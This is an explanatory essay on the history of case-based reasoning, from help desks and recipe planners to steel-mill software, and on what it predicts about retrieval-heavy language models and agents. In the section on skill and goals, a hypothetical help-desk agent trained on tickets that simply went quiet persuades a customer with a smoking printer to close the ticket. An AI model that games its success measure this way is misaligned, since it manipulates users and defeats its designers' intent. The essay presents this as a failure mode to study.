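# What the History of Case-Based Reasoning Predicts About Generalization in Retrieval-Heavy Models

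## What is case-based reasoning, and which of today's models resemble it?

Case-based reasoning is a method in artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adjusting its solution. Researchers in the United States built the first such systems in the early 1980s, and by 1990 a few companies used them in daily work. Each system holds a collection of cases, called the case base. Each case records a past problem, what someone did about it and, often, how that turned out. A case used to solve a new problem is called a precedent.

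Much of the practical AI of that period ran on general rules. An expert system for medical diagnosis, for example, held several hundred if-then statements and chained them together to reach a conclusion. A case-based system instead starts from remembered episodes. *CBR in Context* (1996), David Leake's overview of the field, opens with a father asking his two-year-old son which way to turn at an intersection. The child picks a turn and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." They had taken that turn the day before on the way to the supermarket.

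Leake writes that case-based reasoning works only if similar problems have similar solutions and future problems resemble past ones. The first condition has decent support. *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, by López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues, cites theoretical work in which it holds on average for simple scenarios, and reports that it holds in many real domains. The full similarity assumption, which practitioners usually make, adds that the most similar case is also the most useful one. Several researchers in the field have challenged that addition.

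### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided the method into a cycle that most later work has kept: retrieve, reuse, revise, retain. Watson and Marir (1994), in *Case-based reasoning*, reproduced a printer case from CBR-Express, then the leading commercial product for help desks. The case's title gives a damaged ink cartridge as the cause of black stains, and its description mentions small round dots on the page. The case also lists three questions with the answers that fit it: there is a print quality problem, it looks like black stains, and cleaning paper does not remove it. The recommended action is to check the toner cartridge and replace it if it is low or damaged.

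Suppose a customer calls about black stains from a newer model of printer, and cleaning paper has not helped. In the retrieve step, the software compares the call with the stored cases and finds that the cartridge case is the closest. In the reuse step, the help desk gives the old advice but recommends a different cartridge to fit the newer model. The field calls this kind of change adaptation. In the revise step, the customer tries the new cartridge, but the stains remain, so a technician traces them to a scratched drum and replaces it. In the retain step, the help desk stores a new case recording that replacing the drum fixed the stains and replacing the cartridge did not. The next caller with that model gets a better answer without anyone having to write a rule.

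Much of the revise step happens outside the system. Someone has to try the solution in the real world or ask an expert, and Aamodt and Plaza note that in medicine the results of a treatment can take months to appear. The system may store the case in the meantime, but it has to mark it as unevaluated. The retain step makes the method a form of learning. Aamodt and Plaza argue that keeping a concrete experience is usually easier than generalizing from it, which makes the method attractive where nobody knows the general principle.

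In practice, few systems ran the whole cycle on their own. Watson and Marir found that many commercial tools mainly retrieved and reused cases, and left revision to the people who managed the case base. When a consultation in CBR-Express ended without a good enough match, the help desk could save the transcript as an unresolved case. An administrator later found the answer and completed the case.

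### Finding the nearest case

Before a system can compare cases, someone must decide which features to file them under. This is indexing. For the printer desk the features might be the symptom, the effect of cleaning paper and the printer model. A common retrieval method, as López de Mántaras and colleagues describe it, then scores every stored case in two stages. A local measure rates how alike the old and new problems are on each single feature, here from 0 to 1. The overall similarity is the weighted average of those ratings:

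similarity(new, old) = (w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + wₙ·sₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s₁ is the similarity on the first feature, w₁ is that feature's importance, and n is the number of features. The system ranks the cases by this score and returns the k highest-scoring cases, where the designer picks k. This is why the method is called k-nearest-neighbor retrieval.

In this example, the symptom has a weight of 3, the cleaning test 2 and the printer model 1. The cartridge case matches the new call on the symptom and the cleaning test but not on the model, so it scores (3 + 2 + 0)/6, or 0.83. Another stored case concerns faint print on the newer model, which cleaning also failed to fix. It scores (0 + 2 + 1)/6, or 0.50, so the system retrieves the cartridge case. If the weight on the printer model rises from 1 to 4, the scores become 0.56 and 0.67, and the system retrieves the faint-print case instead,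 although the case base has not changed. Watson and Marir regard the choice of weights as the biggest problem with the method. The formula does not determine the weights, so an expert or user sets them by hand, or a learning procedure tunes them.

### Where the idea came from

The method grew out of research on human memory. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people store their knowledge of common situations as scripts, such as the usual course of a visit to a restaurant or a doctor. But experiments found that people confused events with similar scripts, such as scenes at a doctor's office and a dentist's, which was a problem for the theory. In Schank's next theory, published in 1982, remembered episodes could share structure, and reminding, in which a new situation brings an old one to mind, was central. A planner who runs into trouble recalls a past plan and alters it,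 which is most of what case-based reasoning involves.

Janet Kolodner, who worked in Schank's group at Yale, built CYRUS, the first program that fits the description. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. It grouped episodes that had features in common and filed each one by how it differed from the rest of its group. Later programs borrowed the design, including CHEF, which made new recipes by altering old ones.

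A separate line of research began at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst, where Edwina Rissland's group included several legal scholars. Lawyers routinely argue from precedents, which are themselves judgments about what is right. The group's program HYPO used past cases to build arguments for both parties instead of producing a single answer.

Much of the practical appeal of case-based reasoning came from the problems with rule-based systems. Developers found it hard to get experts to state their rules, needed years to build a system, and struggled to maintain it. Gathering case histories looked easier. Watson and Marir pass on an argument from Dearden and Bridge that applies to help desks. A manufacturer that knew about a fault would probably not release the product, so nobody could have written rules in advance for many of the faults that customers report. Developers can add a case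 as soon as someone has solved the first complaint about a fault.

Some of the hopes for case-based reasoning came true. Engineers at Lockheed in Palo Alto had to decide which airplane parts to treat together in an autoclave, a large oven for composite materials. No theory covered the job, and only a few experienced people could do it well. The company began developing a case-based system in 1987 and used it regularly from autumn 1990.

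General Dynamics comes closer to a comparison of cases with rules. In 1986 its Electric Boat division began a rule-based system for selecting and fitting valves in ships' pipelines. The first tests went well, but the system soon proved hard to keep up to date and broke down on problems its rules did not cover. The division switched to cases and fielded the new system in 1990. Aamodt and Plaza report that it handled 20,000 problems between December 1990 and September 1991 at about 10% less than the cost of the manual procedures, a saving of $240,000. They also report that each system took five person-years to develop, so the cases took no less work than the rules, and the engineers had used the old rules to structure and fill the first case base. The system succeeded in a setting where the same kinds of trouble kept coming back, but these figures do not show how well such a system handles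 new kinds.

### Three ways for a model to be retrieval-heavy

Most of today's prominent AI systems run on language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody writes their rules by hand or fills a case base for them during training, but some of what they do still resembles case-based reasoning. A model is retrieval-heavy if its output depends strongly on particular examples close to the input, whether those examples are in an external store, the prompt or the training data. These arrangements are very different, and we can learn more from case-based reasoning about some of them than about others.

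Retrieval-augmented generation, surveyed by Tang, Li and colleagues in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), gives a language model an external store of documents without changing the model. A separate component searches the store for passages relevant to the query, and the model writes its answer from the query and the passages. In older systems the designer decided in advance when to search. Agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools, choose whether to search, what to search for and how often. Sometimes the search uses the same algorithm as case-based reasoning, nearest-neighbor lookup. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites kNN-LM, a 2020 system that used it to improve a language model's predictions.

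However, a document is not yet a case, because a case can also record whether its past uses succeeded or failed. *Springdrift* (2026), a design for long-running agents, gives the example of a document that ordinary search has returned ten times. The search treats the document the same whether those ten uses ended in success or in failure.

Some recent agents do store cases in this fuller sense. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built one around a growing "case bank". Each entry holds a state (the situation the agent faced), the action it took and the reward, a number for how well the action did. Facing a new state s with a case bank M, the agent draws a case c with probability μ(c | s, M). The language model then reads that case and produces an action a with probability p(a | s, c). Summing over all the cases gives the agent's overall behavior:

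π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

The first factor is the retrieve step. The second covers reuse and what Zhou and colleagues call revision. Their model reworks the old case before anyone has tried the result, whereas Aamodt and Plaza put revision after the test. Once the reward comes back, the agent adds the new entry to the bank, which is the retain step. The language model never changes, so all the learning goes into the bank and into μ, the policy for choosing cases. Zhou and colleagues report that the case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks unlike the examples the system had trained on or stored.

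Commercial agents have moved the same way. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a feature that lets agents keep files of notes between sessions, and the company's documentation, *Using agent memory*, lists "prior mistakes" among the things worth keeping. One customer, Rakuten, credits the feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors, but this is a testimonial in a product announcement, with no explanation of how the errors were measured. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's memory from document lookup because the agent forms memories from its own experience, then merges, corrects or discards them. Case-based reasoning researchers have noticed the resemblance to their field. *Case-Based Reasoning Meets Large Language Models* (Bach, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Leake and Watson, sets out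 a research program for combining the two.

A user who wants a model to sort customer reviews can paste a few labeled reviews into the prompt, and the model will often pick up the pattern without further training. The pasted reviews serve as a small case base. It is harder to tell whether the model copies the nearest example's label or works out the general rule, because both usually lead to the same answer.

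*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which applying a rule and copying the closest example give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one prompt, *-il* marks small things, *-or* big ones, *-um* a single thing and *-nak* many. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, including a single big thing with the ending *-or-um*, and asks for the form of *wug* that means many big ones. The rule gives *wug-or-nak*, whereas copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

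Six of 17 models strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one, and three fell in between. Size does not explain the split, because Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh as large, applied the rule. This kind of copying is an example of precedent matching, which is behavior that depends on nearby examples and fails without them. Abstraction is behavior that follows a general rule and so does not need nearby examples.

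**Nearby training examples.** A model may also behave as if it were consulting precedents when it has no store to search and no examples in its prompt. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) call a model's reasoning case-based if its accuracy on a question falls when training leaves out the examples around that question. They state explicitly that they do not mean a program that searches a database.

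To test for this, they trained GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, on sums of two numbers below 100. When they chose the test sums at random, the model got all of them right. Then they held out every sum in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. This removed only 441 of about 10,000 examples, but accuracy on the held-out sums fell sharply. Because the model is so small and the task is narrow, the experiment is more useful for defining case-based reasoning than for judging current models.

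Research on memorization offers a more general way to measure this kind of dependence. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes a score, due to Vitaly Feldman, that measures how much better a model predicts an example when that example was in its training data than when it was not. Mislabeled examples score high because nothing else in the data would lead a model to the wrong label. The same comparison can measure how much including one example in the training data changes the model's prediction for another.

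Often, though, there may be no single precedent. *Under the Influence* (2026) chose behaviors that plausibly depended on specific training examples, and even in those cases interactions among examples played a considerable part.

The history of case-based systems applies directly to systems with an external store, especially agents like Memento that store outcomes with their cases. These agents have the same parts as the printer desk, and those parts can fail in the same ways. The lessons about retrieval also apply to a plain document store, but the lessons about retention apply only if the system also writes to the store.

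The connection to case-based reasoning is already an analogy when the examples are in the prompt. They are separate, visible and easy to remove, but nobody wrote down the similarity measure that the model applies to them. The analogy is looser for training examples, because no one can look up the case behind a prediction and correct it, or reduce the weight on a misleading feature. Good performance near familiar examples and poor performance away from them may carry over, and an experimenter can check for this pattern by removing the nearby examples.

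A system can also be retrieval-heavy in several of these ways at once. Memento, for example, fetches a case from its store and places it in the prompt for a trained model to read. Retrieving an excellent case helps little if the model then copies it when it should adapt it.

### Skill and goals

The child at the intersection found the way, but the route he remembered was for buying a donut, and his father had asked only where they should turn. If his father had wanted to go to the park, the boy would have remembered the route just as well but led them to the wrong place.

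Classical case-based systems mostly avoided this trouble because the goal came from outside the system. In Leake's account, a case-based planner is given a goal, retrieves a plan for a similar goal, and adapts that plan to the difference. Lockheed's system had no way to acquire a goal other than filling ovens well. Still, like any store of outcomes, its case base contained, to some extent, somebody's judgments about which outcomes are good. Each past load was labelled a success or a failure, and those labels presuppose a standard for a good load.

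Training shapes both what a language model can do and what it tends to aim at, often through the same examples. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, a help-desk agent might rely on past cases that all counted as successes once the customer stopped writing. For ordinary faults, fixing the printer also ends the correspondence, so pursuing either goal leads to much the same result. But suppose a customer reports that the printer is smoking, and no stored case resembles this. The agent might lack the skill to help and offer useless advice about cartridges. Or it might skillfully pursue the wrong goal, writing a fluent, well-judged message that persuades the customer to close the ticket. Testing the agent on familiar faults would not have revealed either failure, and greater skill makes the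 second one worse.

When a retrieval-heavy model faces a situation without a close precedent, we can ask whether it can still do the task and whether it still pursues the goal its designers intended. Four decades of case-based systems provide a lot of evidence on the first question, most of it directly relevant to models with an external store. They provide much less on the second, because the systems' designers nearly always supplied the goal.

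## Is the most similar precedent the right one to follow?

The printer desk retrieved a different case once the weight on the printer's model went up. A harder problem is that people file a case before they know which later problems it could help with, and the system finds it again only if a new problem shows the features they filed it under. Janet Kolodner's *An introduction to case-based reasoning* (1992) calls this the indexing problem, or the problem of retrieving applicable cases at appropriate times. Kolodner's *Introduction* (1993) to a journal issue on the subject divides it into two tasks. When the system stores a case, it has to label the case with the situations in which it will apply. When it meets a new problem, it has to work out enough about that problem to arrive at the same labels.

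Kolodner gives the example of a football expert who knows how to plan a fork and ought to notice the chance for one in chess. The two games share few concrete features, and the resemblance appears only in more abstract terms, such as two sides that each plan against the other. Sometimes the system must calculate the feature that matters. The ratio of the defenders' strength to the attackers' predicts who will win a battle, but neither number does alone, so a system that compares them separately will keep finding the wrong battles. Calculating every feature of this kind would take too much computation, so the system also needs guidance about which ones to derive.

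The recipe program CHEF got that guidance by explaining its failures. It once turned a vanilla soufflé recipe into a strawberry one, and the soufflé did not rise. CHEF worked out that the pulped strawberries had added too much liquid for the leavening, and filed the case under soufflés with fruit. The next time it planned a fruit soufflé, CHEF retrieved this failure as a warning before it started. Without the knowledge to explain what had gone wrong, it would have had no reason to prefer the label "fruit" to "strawberries" or "red". PROTOS, which diagnosed hearing disorders, got its explanations from a human teacher. After a mistake, it stored a link from the case that had looked right to the one that was right, labeled with the feature that distinguished them.

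Much early research tried to settle in advance the labels used to retrieve cases. As López de Mántaras and colleagues explain, a carefully designed vocabulary of index terms lets a system find relevant cases without the heavy computation of comparing their whole structure. Domeshek (1991), in *Indexing Stories as Social Advice*, built such a vocabulary for Abby, a program that retrieved stories to advise people with romantic problems. Its labels used a fixed format to describe problems and their causes in terms of people's intentions. A story about two colleagues could then help someone with a family quarrel if both problems had the same kind of cause.

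However, someone has to read each case and assign the terms. *Perspectives on Building Embedded Conceptual Parsers*, which discusses a customer-service program called Casper, notes that generating index terms automatically from the text costs less and is more consistent. But those terms will tend to reproduce the text's surface features, which the abstract vocabulary was meant to avoid. Fixing a vocabulary in advance also means guessing which distinctions will matter, and the guess is least reliable for a new kind of problem. Kolodner suggests relabeling a case when it proves inappropriate, or when someone points out that the system should have used it. People tend to notice when the system retrieves an inappropriate case, but they can fail to notice for years that it is overlooking a good one, because it still returns some other case.

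### Déjà Vu and the steel mill

Without good labels, a designer can use overall similarity instead and hope that the closest case is also the most useful. Smyth and Keane tested this in *Experiments on adaptation-guided retrieval in case-based design* (1995), using Déjà Vu, a program that wrote control software for the vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. A case might hold the code for moving a vehicle from one station to another. Their ordinary similarity measure scored identical features highest, features of the same general type lower, and more distantly related features lower still.

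The alternative, adaptation-guided retrieval, estimates how hard each case would be to adapt to the new problem. Déjà Vu had small routines that each made one kind of change, such as turning one-speed motion into two-speed motion. It first discarded any case with a relevant difference that no routine could handle, then ranked the rest by the changes they needed, including the side effects of those changes.

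For example, suppose the new problem is to move a loaded vehicle at two speeds, and the stored case moves an empty one at a single speed. Déjà Vu has routines for handling both differences. But at the higher speed the vehicle uses more power and may run out, and when loaded it needs its platform at a height that suits the coil. The program detects both complications during retrieval and counts them against the case.

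In the first trial, Smyth and Keane used 45 cases from one factory layout and posed 45 new problems from the same layout. Ordinary similarity picked the easiest case to adapt 70% of the time. In the second trial, they used 120 cases from eight layouts, again with 45 problems, and the accuracy of ordinary similarity fell to 12%. Adaptation-guided retrieval scored 100% in both trials. Similarity did badly because it ranked cases from the same layout as the new problem higher, since they mentioned the same stations and vehicles, although a case from another layout was often easier to adapt. The shared layout had the same effect as putting too much weight on the printer's model.

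The 100% score is less impressive than it looks. Smyth and Keane say only that they computed the most adaptable case for each problem. If they used the same adaptation knowledge that guides retrieval, the correct answers came from the method being tested, and a perfect score shows little more than that a quick estimate agreed with a fuller one. They also conclude that using this knowledge "ensures" that the system always retrieves the most adaptable case, but this seems to follow from the design more than from the results.

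The fall from 70% to 12% is harder to dismiss, since both trials used the same standard. But the second case base was larger and more varied, so there were more wrong cases to pick, and no trial varied the layouts while keeping the size fixed. Smyth and Keane also concede that better weights would have improved the similarity measure, but they argue that such weights would only bring in the adaptation knowledge indirectly. Similarity can therefore be a good guide if someone already knows what makes a case useful and builds that into the measure.

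Another experiment compared the two methods by the time taken to solve a problem, a measure that neither method defines. With 100 cases and 45 problems, the adaptation-guided version averaged 2.07 seconds and the similarity-based version 6.22. Some of the difference came from adaptation work already done during retrieval, so it overstates the benefit of choosing better cases. Both versions solved the problems, so in this mill a poor choice of precedent delayed the solution but didn't prevent it. A system with less adaptation knowledge would be more likely to fail, because its most similar case might be impossible to adapt.

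### People need a hint

People have a similar weakness. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumor with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, and weak rays would leave the tumor unharmed. The solution is to aim weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumor. Keane reports in *Analogical Asides on Case-Based Reasoning* that only about 10% of people think of this unaided. Others first memorized a story about a general who sent his army to a fortress in small groups, along different roads, to arrive at the same time, because large groups would set off mines on the roads. When the experimenters asked these people to use the story, about 80% solved the tumor problem.

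The two figures compare people who had read the story with people who had not, so they do not show whether the hard part is retrieving the precedent or using it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe a comparison that can show this, in which everyone reads the story but only some people get a hint that it might help. If the hint improves performance, the people without it must have had trouble retrieving the story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that transfer from one subject area to another, as in the tumor problem, often depended on the hint. People remembered the fortress story and could apply it to the tumor problem, but they often did not think of it without the hint.

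López de Mántaras and colleagues write that case-based reasoning researchers, who had commonly assumed that human memory indexes experiences by abstract principles, reacted to this kind of result with skepticism and shock. One model that fits the evidence is MAC/FAC, by Kenneth Forbus and colleagues. Its first stage is a filter that takes little computation, ignores structure, and generally lets through whatever closely resembles the new situation. Its second stage compares structure, for example that the general divides an army as the doctor divides the rays, but only for memories that passed the filter, so the model can miss the fortress story even though its structure matches.

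Large organizations had the same difficulty with their databases of "lessons learned", which record what went wrong or right so that others can benefit. In *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, Aha, Weber and colleagues talked to many intended users and to staff at organizations including the US Navy, NASA and the Department of Energy. They found that people did not use the standalone systems. Searching was separate from the work users were doing, and they had to interpret whatever it returned. They also had to realize, in the middle of a task, that a relevant lesson might exist, which Gick and Holyoak's subjects needed a hint to do.

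To fix this, Aha and colleagues put the hint into the planning software. Their program monitored each decision as the user made it and brought up a lesson when its conditions matched. One lesson was to increase medical supplies by a third if the climate was tropical. In 100 simulated plans for evacuating civilians, lessons cut the average duration from 39 hours 50 minutes to 32 hours 48 minutes, and casualties among evacuees from 11.5% to 8.7%. However, the researchers chose 11 clear and relevant lessons from a Navy repository of 5,120, expressed their conditions in a form the program could check, and built the simulation around them. The test shows that a relevant lesson can help if it appears when the user needs it, but it gives little evidence about how to find that lesson among thousands of loosely written ones.

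### Does surface similarity mislead today's retrievers?

These findings suggest that surface matches should mislead a retrieval-heavy model most under a shift, when the problems or the stored cases come from different conditions than before. Within one mill or one line of printers, surface similarity mostly goes together with usefulness, so it is a good guide. When conditions change, similar-looking cases may no longer be useful, but the model will still find them, because something in a large store will nearly always share some names or wording with the new problem. A retriever that selects for usefulness should be less affected.

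Many systems still choose precedents by similarity. *CHAIRO* (2026), a method for content moderation, turns each labeled example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then fetches the nearest examples and has a language model reason from their labels. Two posts with similar wording can deserve opposite decisions, and an embedding may not separate them.

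Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, study questions whose most helpful documents look unrelated. For example, someone asks whether they can reuse the water that drains into the plates under their potted plants. A similarity search looks for pages about reusing plant water, but the useful page explains how runoff water can cause harm. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of such questions, keyword search scored 14.5 out of 100 on a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. If the first results are unhelpful, documents similar to them usually are too, and one method that expanded the search with documents similar to those already found scored only 10.1.

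A common remedy is to have a language model reorder the first hundred results by how well they support a line of reasoning. This helps, but like MAC/FAC, it cannot recover a document that the first search missed. Kim and colleagues' method writes out the steps needed to answer the question, picks the step that most needs support, and searches again for that support. It scored 24.7 on BRIGHT, against 19.1 for the best competing method trained on comparable data. BRIGHT consists of questions for which resemblance tends to fail, so these scores don't measure how often resemblance fails in ordinary use.

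*RL-Index* (2026) revives the older idea of better labels but has a language model write them. Before anyone searches, the model rewrites each document to spell out what it could help with. In one example, the question was how a consumer would choose between two lotteries, and the relevant document consisted mainly of reference links. Rewriting the document raised its similarity to the question from 0.04 to 0.35, enough for the search to find it. This method removes much of the labor that made hand indexing expensive. Future questions still have to be anticipated, although a model can cover far more of them than a team of indexers could.

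Models also have trouble with unobvious analogies when no search is involved. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark that tested whether language models could tell deep analogies between stories from superficial ones. The models did well when surface and structural similarities favored the same answer, and struggled when the analogy was not apparent on the surface. Models have improved greatly since then, but distant analogies remain a research problem. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of such analogies, includes tasks that models failed when asked directly but solved with a procedure for reworking concepts and reflecting on the attempt. The procedure still left substantial room for improvement.

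### Training a retriever for usefulness

The most direct test of the older lesson comes from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason by Analogy via Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They gave small language models a worked solution to another problem while the models tackled competition mathematics. A standard retriever, given a problem q, picks the stored solution c whose embedding is closest:

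choose c to maximize e(q) · e(c)

Here e(q) and e(c) are the embeddings, and their product is larger when they are more alike. Xiao and colleagues instead wanted the solution that most improves the model's chance of reaching the correct answer a*:

choose c to maximize P(a = a* | q, c)

Computing this for every pair was impractical, so they used another model, GPT-4o, to label whether the two problems in a pair called for transferable reasoning. They trained a retriever to rank the pairs labeled as transferable above the others. They then trained the problem-solving model by reinforcement learning, with one retrieved solution in each prompt and a reward only for a correct final answer.

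In one example, the problem was about people choosing chairs in a row, and the retriever returned a solution about coloring the corners of a polygon. Both require counting arrangements under a rule about neighbors. The model was right in 13 of 32 attempts with this precedent, while a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no precedents was right once.

Across four competitions, the method raised average accuracy from 43.3% to 47.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 64.4% to 67.0% for Qwen3-4B. These gains are modest, but the comparison between retrievers on Qwen3-1.7B is more informative. The middle column gives the share of problems for which the retriever's top result was a solution that GPT-4o rated as relevant.

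| Worked solution in the prompt | Relevant first choice | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 43.3% |
| Random, same type of problem | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, off the shelf | 2.3% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, trained for usefulness | 14.7% | 40.5% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT, off the shelf | 7.2% | 40.7% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT, trained for usefulness | 43.5% | 47.4% |

Precedents from a strong general-purpose retriever gave barely better results than random ones, and worse results than no precedent. The random figure comes from swapping the solutions at test time, so the comparison is not exact. Even Reason-ModernColBERT, already trained on material that requires reasoning, lowered accuracy until Xiao and colleagues trained it further. The middle column has some of the circularity of Déjà Vu's 100%, since GPT-4o supplied both the training and test labels, but the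 accuracy column avoids this because the mathematics determines which answers are correct.

This is good evidence that resemblance can be a poor proxy for usefulness. It is weaker evidence for the prediction about shifts, because Xiao and colleagues did not compare the same retriever on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. To save money, they also had GPT-4o judge only pairs with the same broad label, such as algebra or geometry, reasoning that useful transfer between types is rare. The retriever therefore had no training examples of the most distant analogies, which would correspond to football and chess.

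Usefulness also depends on the goal. Xiao and colleagues counted a precedent as useful if it led to a correct answer, while Smyth and Keane counted it as useful if it took little work to adapt. If a help desk trained its retriever on tickets that customers stopped answering, it would get precedents that help end the correspondence, whether or not they solve the customer's problem.

Finding the right precedent was also not enough. When Xiao and colleagues gave solutions chosen by their best retriever to the model trained without precedents, its accuracy fell from 43.3% to 37.7%. Gick and Holyoak's subjects mostly needed someone to point them to the right story, but this model did worse with the right kind of precedent until it was trained to use them.

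## Can an old solution be fitted to a new situation?

The printer desk only had to name a different cartridge to reuse its old advice for a newer printer. Larger differences between problems require larger changes, and researchers classify kinds of adaptation by how much of the old solution each one keeps.

The simplest kind of adaptation is to copy the old solution unchanged, which Watson and Marir call null adaptation. It suits problems that take a lot of reasoning but have few possible answers. A bank may ask a loan applicant dozens of questions, yet it can only grant the loan, reject it or refer the application to someone else. The bank can often reuse its decision from a similar past case.

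Substitution replaces parts of the old solution and keeps its structure. *Learning to Improve Case Adaptation by Introspective Reasoning and CBR* (Leake, Kinley and Wilson, 1995) describes DIAL, a program that planned responses to disasters. In one problem, the air in an elementary school was making students ill. DIAL retrieved the plan for a factory with the same problem. Many of the steps applied, but one was to notify the workers' union, and schoolchildren don't have a union. People who read the story often suggest notifying the parents instead.

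Transformation adds, removes or reorders steps in a stored solution. In *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, Muñoz-Avila and Cox give the example of a plan for traveling from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to San Jose. A traveler going only as far as San Francisco and short of cash can drop the shuttle to San Jose and add a stop at a cash machine.

A system can also store the reasoning behind a plan and replay it on the new problem. Suppose the planner once rejected having a passenger board the plane at a subway station because there was no plane there. When planning the next trip, it can check whether that reason still holds and, if so, skip that option. Replay needs no rules for altering finished plans, but it needs a record of the reasoning. A help-desk ticket usually records what fixed the printer but not what the technician ruled out.

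Adapting an old plan can be harder than making a new one, as Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995. Critics have used this result against the whole approach. Muñoz-Avila and Cox reply that the proof assumes a planner that changes the old plan as little as possible, which many planners don't try to do. Replaying old reasoning is as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case, but it was significantly faster on average in the experiments they know of.

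### Beef with broccoli

The recipe program CHEF shows what a hard adaptation involves. Hammond (1986), in *Case-based Planning*, gave it ten recipes, mostly Szechwan, and asked it for new ones. One request had three goals, which were to make a stir-fry, use beef and include broccoli. CHEF retrieved its recipe for beef with green beans, which met the first two goals and came close on broccoli, since green beans are also a vegetable.

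The first changes were easy. CHEF replaced the beans with broccoli and used a stored rule about broccoli to add a step for chopping it. The new recipe was to stir-fry the beef for one minute, add the broccoli, and stir-fry everything for three more minutes. CHEF also listed the expected results, including tender beef and crisp broccoli.

Hammond tested CHEF's recipes with rules that simulated cooking. In the simulation, the broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced the failure back through the same rules and found that the broccoli had cooked in 4.8 teaspoons of liquid, which the beef had released during stir-frying. CHEF also checked whether any part of this causal chain served a goal. The liquid served none, so the recipe could do without it. But the step that produced the liquid also made the beef tender, so CHEF couldn't simply delete that step.

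This explanation matched one of about twenty general types of planning problem, in which a side effect of one action spoils the conditions for another happening at the same time. CHEF had three strategies for that type. It looked for a way to cook the beef that released no liquid and for an extra step that would remove the liquid, but found neither, so it used the third strategy and split the stir-frying step in two. The repaired recipe was to stir-fry the broccoli alone for three minutes, take it out, stir-fry the beef, and put the broccoli back for the last half minute.

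CHEF then stored the recipe with a warning. The rule about liquid applied to any meat, and the rule about sogginess to any crisp vegetable, so CHEF filed the warning under "meat" and "crisp vegetable". When Hammond next asked for chicken with snow peas, CHEF retrieved the warning before choosing a recipe. It passed over a recipe for chicken with green beans, which looked more like the request, and adapted the beef and broccoli recipe instead. The new recipe called for cooking the snow peas separately from the start.

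### Where the repair came from

CHEF took the ingredients, the quantities and most of the steps from the old recipe. It used causal rules to work out that the broccoli would be soggy, why, and how widely the lesson applied. It then drew the repair from general strategies, not from another recipe.

CHEF's causal rules let it learn the right lesson from a single failure. Hammond contrasts this with programs that learned from repetition. One of them, IPP, read news stories and concluded that attacks by the Irish Republican Army always killed two people, because that was the number in every story it had read.

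However, CHEF's simulated failures came from the same rules it used to explain them, so it could always explain what went wrong, which a real cook can't always do. If a real dish failed for a reason missing from the rules, the simulation would have shown a success. The 21 recipes that CHEF created don't give a success rate either, because Hammond chose most of the requests to provoke a failure or to test what CHEF had learned from one.

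Even with a complete set of causal rules, one change often made another necessary. CHEF's recipe for stir-fried fish used rice wine to mask an unpleasant taste of iodine. When asked to add peanuts, CHEF also added salt to bring out their flavor. The salt brought back the iodine taste, which CHEF detected only by simulating the recipe. More rice wine covered the taste but ruined the texture of the fish, so CHEF replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger.

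An old solution can also include a repair that the new problem doesn't need. CHEF had added egg white to its strawberry soufflé to balance the liquid from the fruit. When Hammond had it make a chocolate soufflé from that recipe, the extra egg white made the result dry. The ingredient list doesn't show that some of the egg white was added because of the strawberries. To decide whether to keep a step from an old solution, a system needs information about why the step is there.

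### Why many systems left adaptation to the user

Few developers could write a set of rules like CHEF's for their own subject. By 1995, according to Leake and colleagues, the most effective way to build a working case-based system was to skip adaptation, show the retrieved cases to a person and let that person make the changes. They add that the user may need considerable expertise, which limits the approach's value to beginners. Adaptation remained a problem. *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning* (Ye, 2022), a thesis supervised by Leake, reports that researchers often consider adaptation the hardest of the four steps and that many systems include little or none of it.

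Adapting an old solution is hard partly because general rules are hard to use and specific rules are hard to collect. "Add a step to remove the harmful side effect" applies to many plans but does not specify which step to add. Leake and colleagues give the example of an X-ray treatment that would destroy a tumor but expose the spinal cord to too much radiation. The specific rule, to rotate the source of the rays, is easy to apply, but somebody has to know it already, and it is useless outside radiation treatment. DIAL was meant to avoid this problem by storing each successful adaptation as a separate case. In 1995 it had only two disaster plans and four test stories, too few to show how well the idea would scale.

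Déjà Vu, the program for steel-mill vehicles, used rules to adapt its cases automatically. According to Smyth's *Case Adaptation & Reuse in Déjà Vu*, this required 30 to 60 specialized routines for that one subject, plus about four general strategies for resolving conflicts between them. The strategies were necessary because each routine made its change independently of the others. Smyth hoped to reuse the strategies elsewhere but expected to need new routines for each new subject.

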